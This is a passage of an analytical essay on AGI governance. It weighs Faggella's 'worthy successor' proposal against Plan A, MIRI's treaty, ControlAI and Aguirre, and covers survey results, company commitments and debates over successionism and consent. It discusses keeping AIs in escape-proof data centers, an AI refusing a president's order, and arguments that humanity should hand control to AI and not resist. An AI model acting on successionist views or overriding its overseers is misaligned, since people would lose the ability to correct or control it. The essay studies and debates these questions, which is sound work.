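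Cukor's argument could help coordination in a way he may not intend. If adoption matters more than getting there first, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high. If that payoff were below 3, a state would prefer to wait as long as its rival waited too. *Against Racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. But cheap, plentiful models are evidence about today's AI, and a superintelligence might be different. Faggella thinks it would be. His essay warns that whoever dominates these technologies could become the "final human empire", so he probably disagrees with Cukor about how much the winner would gain.

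Joel Predd, an engineer at RAND who co-wrote its work on five hard national security problems from AGI, is less sure what is coming. As Faggella summarizes him, leaders should treat AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain, and assume it will be transformational if it arrives. That favors measures that are useful on any timetable, such as protecting labs from theft. Predd sees an obstacle in progress outpacing the capacity to govern it, which Faggella had also feared in 2019.

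### The Millennium Project's designs

Faggella and Russell are both listed as participants in an online survey that the Millennium Project, a global network of futurists, ran in late 2023 for *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer. Respondents rated the effectiveness of five governance designs.

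| Design | Rated high or very high | Rated low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 19% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some jobs left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised computing centers | 42% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

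None of these designs had strong support from the panel. The leading one got high ratings from 90 of the 179 people, and a UN agency did barely better than having no owner. The published ratings are totals, so they don't show which design Faggella preferred.

The UN agency would certify each country's system for licensing AGI. Before getting a license, a developer would have to prove that its system was safe and aligned with recognized values. Authorized third parties would then make unscheduled inspections, and governments and the agency could intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders, a stronger penalty than Faggella's essay offers. But the agency would cover only nonmilitary systems, and one respondent predicted that AGI would emerge first from unregulated military research. If so, the race that worries Faggella most would fall outside the agency's authority.

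The supervised computing centers drew the most opposition. A treaty would put the most powerful chips in a limited number of sites and give every member equal access. This would make cheating easier to spot and would reward waiting, since members would share the benefits. Respondents objected that governments would have to surrender their own capabilities, companies would lose profits, and hackers would have an irresistible target. Countries outside the treaty could build their own centers.

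One unnamed respondent wanted an AGI to pass a test of consciousness and sentience, which is close to one of Faggella's criteria for a successor. The study's main recommendations do not include this suggestion.

### The companies' side

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, would start with business. His interview on The Trajectory, whose title includes the phrase "Industry First, Regulators Later", explores how governance could grow from commercial pressure and collaboration between companies in different countries. For example, a bank with branches in 30 countries might refuse to buy any model that had not passed a common safety test. Suppliers in America and China would then both have a reason to take the test, regardless of relations between their governments.

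However, customers mostly pay to protect themselves and have less reason to pay to protect everyone else. They also have no influence over a model that a lab uses only internally. In his notes, Faggella praises Mundie's approach as a "pragmatic foundation", the nearest he comes to endorsing it. He also argues in his essay that trade makes war less likely, but he still wants governments involved.

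His firm, Emerj, has pitched executives more bluntly. Its article *The Millennium Project*, about the project's later book, urges chief executives to help write the rules and to build "regulatory moats" through early safety audits. A company that profits from strict rules has a selfish reason to support them, as Faggella's essay says any workable order requires, but also a selfish reason to write rules that keep competitors out. The article says 51% favored decentralized models, but the decentralized option got 45% in the 2024 study.

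AI companies have twice made joint promises to the White House. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments, such as testing by independent experts. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...", describes the second set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass people. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported the White House's announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal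 controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Competent, independent auditors should improve the chance of catching a company that neglects safety. In the game, though, catching a company after the fact changes nothing unless a penalty follows, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer little more than embarrassment. The announced steps also concern how companies manage their systems, and none requires a company to slow down. The six companies Reuters lists are all American, so their promises don't reassure Washington about Beijing, and they do very little to reassure Beijing.

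The signatures are evidence that rivals can agree on some things. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so hard when some of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A few executives can meet far more easily than 193 governments. They could ask for a penalty that applies to all of them, and each would lose less that way than by stopping alone.

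## How the plan differs from pauses, bans and lasting human control

A binding penalty also needs a date or a condition for lifting it, and people who want AI development to slow down disagree about what that should be. Faggella looks forward to a successor but opposes racing to build one. Several of the best-known advocates of a halt would like it to end one day, and some of them would then give AI a good deal of power.

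### What would end a halt

Plan A is the clearest example. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries move nearly all their AI chips into data centers that each other's auditors can inspect. They cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human minds, keep those AIs in data centers they can't escape from, and put them to work on alignment. If alignment stays unsolved, the pause can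 continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The Plan A team gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

If the alignment work succeeds, people hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, perhaps around 2040. Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone attempting a coup ordered it to. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author wrote that by this stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs" on the hard philosophical problems too, though making AIs that good at philosophy may be very difficult. Plan A is a conditional pause that ends in a partial handoff. Its AIs would hold power on people's behalf,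 whereas Faggella's successor would inherit it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a stricter halt to AI development than Faggella does, but he is a transhumanist and does not object to superintelligence as such. Faggella titled their interview *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Yudkowsky's idea is to halt AI, make some people much more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would hold back superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely". They concede that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections.

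Plan A is less favorable to augmentation. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why "Plan S", the scenario's longer halt, left it out, a co-author replied that "superbabies" might race to superintelligence even faster. The co-author also thought it very unlikely that the whole population would be much more intelligent even in 60 years. Yudkowsky's route would take less time because it needs only a small group of enhanced researchers, but that group might also race to superintelligence.

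Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, is closer to the stereotype. In a February 2026 Future of Life Institute interview, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, he argues for banning AI systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans". His episode of Faggella's podcast is titled *A Human-First AI Future*. But *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, not forever. Governments would use the time to build stable institutions, and scientists would work out how to develop transformative AI under human control.

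Connor Leahy, whose interview with Faggella was titled *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, is now ControlAI's US director. According to the hosts of the podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he argues that an outright ban may be safer than pretending people already understand superintelligence. This argument rests on people's current lack of understanding, so it would weaken if they learned more.

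Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote "Keep the Future Human", gives the fullest argument for lasting human control. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists four ways the race could end: somebody stops it, one side wins and disables the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He doubts that anyone can win, because the leader would have to keep its rivals from catching up, and they would see this coming and might attack first, in some cases with nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, supports Aguirre's framework, which would allow powerful AI tools but cap the computation available for anything more dangerous.

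Aguirre concedes that a world full of powerful, independent AIs might be a good one for humans to live in, but he objects that "it wouldn't be our world." Faggella would ask how good that world was and for whom.

| Position | What it restricts | What would end the restriction | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Stockpiling and "foolhardy" development | He sets no condition; evidence of a worthy successor would suit his aims (inferred) | A world body with public support | A handoff |
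| Miotti | AI that can outsmart and overpower humans | About 20 years of work on institutions and science | Governments, by treaty | Transformative AI under human control |
| Leahy | Superintelligence | Much better understanding of it (inferred) | Governments | Open |
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence and work leading to it | Somebody, probably enhanced humans, can align it | Governments, by treaty | Aligned superintelligence |
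| Aguirre, supported by Tegmark | Computation above a legal limit | Something like provable safety guarantees | An international agency | AI tools, with humans in charge |
| Plan A | AI above a rising ceiling | Alignment solved | The US and China, with other countries as near-observers | AIs guard the state and people make policy |

### Signing the same treaty

Faggella could probably accept the early part of any of these agreements, since they all need limits on dangerous development and a way to catch violators, which his world body was meant to provide. Plan A also assumes that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, and Faggella wrote much the same about evolution in 2019. His own plan has no stopping rule, so he might do well to borrow one. MIRI's wording would leave room for the future he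 wants because it includes the word "until".

The trouble would start when somebody proposed ending the halt. Suppose the treaty has held until 2045 and inspectors are reviewing two systems. One, called Clerk, obeys legitimate authorities, has passed every safety test and feels nothing. The other, called Poet, shows strong signs of a rich conscious life and has purposes of its own, but nobody can guarantee that it would preserve humanity.

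A system can be safe for people without being a worthy successor. Clerk might satisfy Plan A, which could let it guard the missiles, and Aguirre might license it as a tool if the guarantees were good enough. Faggella might also welcome it as a tool, but he has a reason to oppose giving it lasting authority, because an unfeeling guardian might never make way for anything better. Poet's great moral value would give Faggella a serious argument for a handoff, but nearly everyone else who had signed the treaty would want it switched off because it isn't safe.

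The signatories would know this vote was coming, so they would fight over the voting rule from the start. If each government had a veto, any one that never wanted a successor could keep the halt in place forever. If a majority could lift the halt, governments that expected to lose would have a reason to leave the treaty before the vote, and perhaps to start racing. A compromise would be to hold separate votes, one on building more capable tools and another, requiring a much larger majority, on any transfer of authority that people could not take back. Faggella and Aguirre could both accept that for quite a while.

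Time is also a problem for Faggella's plan. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to pause for too long. Arms treaties tend to lapse. Russia suspended New START in 2023, three years before it expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips from inspectors, which could be enough to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI possible on ordinary university hardware, which inspectors could not track.

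Plan A therefore proposes finishing within a decade or two, and it says that a vast number of expert-level AIs could solve alignment by then. Faggella also needs an answer about consciousness and moral value. More researchers may not help much with those questions, since there is no agreed test for checking their answers. If the treaty were likely to last 20 years and the science of consciousness took 50, he would have to choose between an untested successor and an indefinite halt.

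### Successionists who would not wait

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, also favors AI succeeding humanity but doesn't share Faggella's caution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as arguing that succession to AI is "inevitable", that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that "we should not resist". He has also argued against centralized control of AI, which he compares to centralized control of people.

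Faggella also thinks that nobody can prevent a succession forever, so he can't object to calling it inevitable. But even if some successor is inevitable, it doesn't follow that any particular one is, or that it has to arrive this decade. People who accept that a succession will happen can still have reasons to delay it. Sutton's argument would count against Faggella's plan only if coordination could affect neither the timing nor the result.

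The difference can be hard to see from outside, because Faggella gives successionists a platform. In September 2025 he held a Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel attended for the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy. Some hoped to merge with machines. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if humans did not survive at all, because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which had learned from human text. That standard is much lower than Faggella's successor criteria, because any chatbot trained on human text would meet it.

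The dissenter at the symposium was Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army who now heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella joked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. The joke was also a fair description of Faggella's political problem, because a proposal that needs "buy-in from the global populace", as he put it in 2019, has to win over people who mostly agree with Carson.

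### The humanist objection and the LessWrong debate

In Vox, Samuel objects that successionists talk as if somebody could measure value from a cosmic vantage point. In her view, value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." She finds it inadequate merely to tell people to remain human, because humans were changing long before gene editing, as when diet reshaped their jaws. She wants a new humanism that would help people decide which changes to accept.

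Faggella answered at the symposium that people should not "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asked whether another carrier might spread it further. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that only humans can matter, but Samuel is asking why humans should care more about the total amount of consciousness than about themselves.

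Faggella could give a better reply: if value is always value to someone, a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would matter to it. That would give people a reason to treat it well, and perhaps to make room for it, but not to make room by disappearing. Faggella's essay makes it harder to defend the conclusion that people should disappear, because in it he asks leaders to "admit there is no universal 'right' for values". If that's true, he can't also tell Samuel that she is wrong to prefer her own species.

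*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Faggella by name and distinguishes two claims that are often treated as one. Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future, and experiential successionism is the view that a universe with AIs and no living things could be at least as good as this one. The post treats mild versions of the first, such as using incorruptible AIs in government, as quite reasonable, but rejects the second.

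The post's main argument is an imaginary conversation in a forest. A "forest successionist" offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that are greener, and asks the visitor to list whatever else real trees have so that the replacements can have more of it. The visitor can't give a complete list, and anything left off it will disappear. The author thinks the same would happen with love or happiness. Complexity, entropy and similar measures all give absurd results if someone maximizes them, and the author accuses Faggella of avoiding this problem by inventing a word of his own, potentia. (Faggella borrowed it from Spinoza.)

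Several readers were unconvinced. One described a superforest with climbable redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and said it would obviously be better than many existing forests. The example shows that an improvement need not be an inferior substitute, but the reader would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, which is rather close to the author's point. Another reader defended Faggella, interpreting potentia as something like life growing more complex while respecting people's individuality, rather than as a quantity to maximize. This reader also thought the podcast questions whether humans must stay in charge without assuming that AIs will take over. This interpretation is attractive but milder than Faggella's own remarks support. He expects a successor to reuse people's hardware once it finds something more productive to do, so he is not putting individuality first.

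The post recommends "territoriality" as an antidote, meaning that people may defend their place in the universe without proving that they deserve it. A reader pointed out that AI developers, and eventually AIs, could claim the same right. The author can answer that a right to keep one's own territory doesn't include a right to seize other people's. That answer works against a violent takeover, but less well if people gradually sell or delegate their influence without anyone breaking a rule.

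Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* focuses more on why the idea spreads. He argues that people who work on a technology they consider dangerous feel a strong tension, which successionism relieves by letting them see themselves as heroes of a good future. This may help to explain the cheerful lab researcher in New York. It fits Faggella less well, since he runs a market research firm and was making his argument years before the current boom. Kulveit's explanation of why people might want to believe in succession also leaves open whether they are right.

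### Who could consent to a handoff

Faggella wants public support and a global process that works out "what would be best for all humans", but he has not explained what would count as permission for a handoff. Governments are the obvious candidates to give it, because they already sign treaties on behalf of their citizens. Those treaties usually have an exit clause, but a handoff might not. If it didn't, a government that agreed to it would give away the power of every later government as well as its own, even though it can normally bind voters only until they replace it.

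Some governments can't plausibly speak for their citizens. Faggella believes "quite firmly" that more democracies would bring more peace and better cooperation, and he worries about states that don't want to give up dictatorship. China's leaders could sign an inspection agreement and keep to it without asking anyone, but it is harder to see how they could consent to a successor on behalf of 1.4 billion people who have never had the chance to vote them out.

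A worldwide referendum would be fairer, though it couldn't justify every plan. A majority can reasonably give up some decisions, as countries do when they set up independent courts and central banks, but it can't consent to other people's deaths. A vote might therefore justify giving an AI control of public affairs, but never a plan in which the losing side ceases to exist. Faggella has so far only hoped that individual people will survive, and he would have a much stronger case for consent if he made their survival a condition.

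The candidate could also distort the vote. A system far more intelligent than people would probably be very good at persuading them. The LessWrong author notes that someone force-fed an addictive drug may go on choosing it. Voters would need to hear the case from humans or from weaker AIs with nothing to gain, preferably before the successor existed.

A reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggested the slogan "Let future people choose AI, not us". Waiting keeps the choice open, and later generations might know much more about consciousness. But the slogan would apply to them too, since they would also have descendants. If every generation followed it strictly, nobody could ever decide. A more workable rule would be to wait as long as people are still learning things that matter to the decision.

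A handoff could also happen without anyone deciding on it. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre describes executives and generals who rely on AI advice because their rivals do, until their job is to click "yes, go ahead". A treaty that only regulated the creation of superintelligence would not cover this. Faggella has as much reason as Aguirre to prevent it, because the systems that ended up in charge would be the ones that gave useful business advice, whether or not they were worthy successors.

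Governments could instead try to settle the question in advance, with a treaty requiring that humans always keep control of AI. Faggella is in no hurry to remove human oversight, so he could accept such a rule for years, but he would object to making it permanent. Plan A would also conflict with a permanent rule, because an AI that can refuse a president's order to launch missiles is no longer under that president's control, even if most people would welcome the refusal. A treaty that applied "until the signatories agree otherwise" could accommodate both Faggella's proposal and Plan A. Under a permanent rule, anyone who later proposed a handoff would first have to persuade governments to repeal the rule that keeps them in power.
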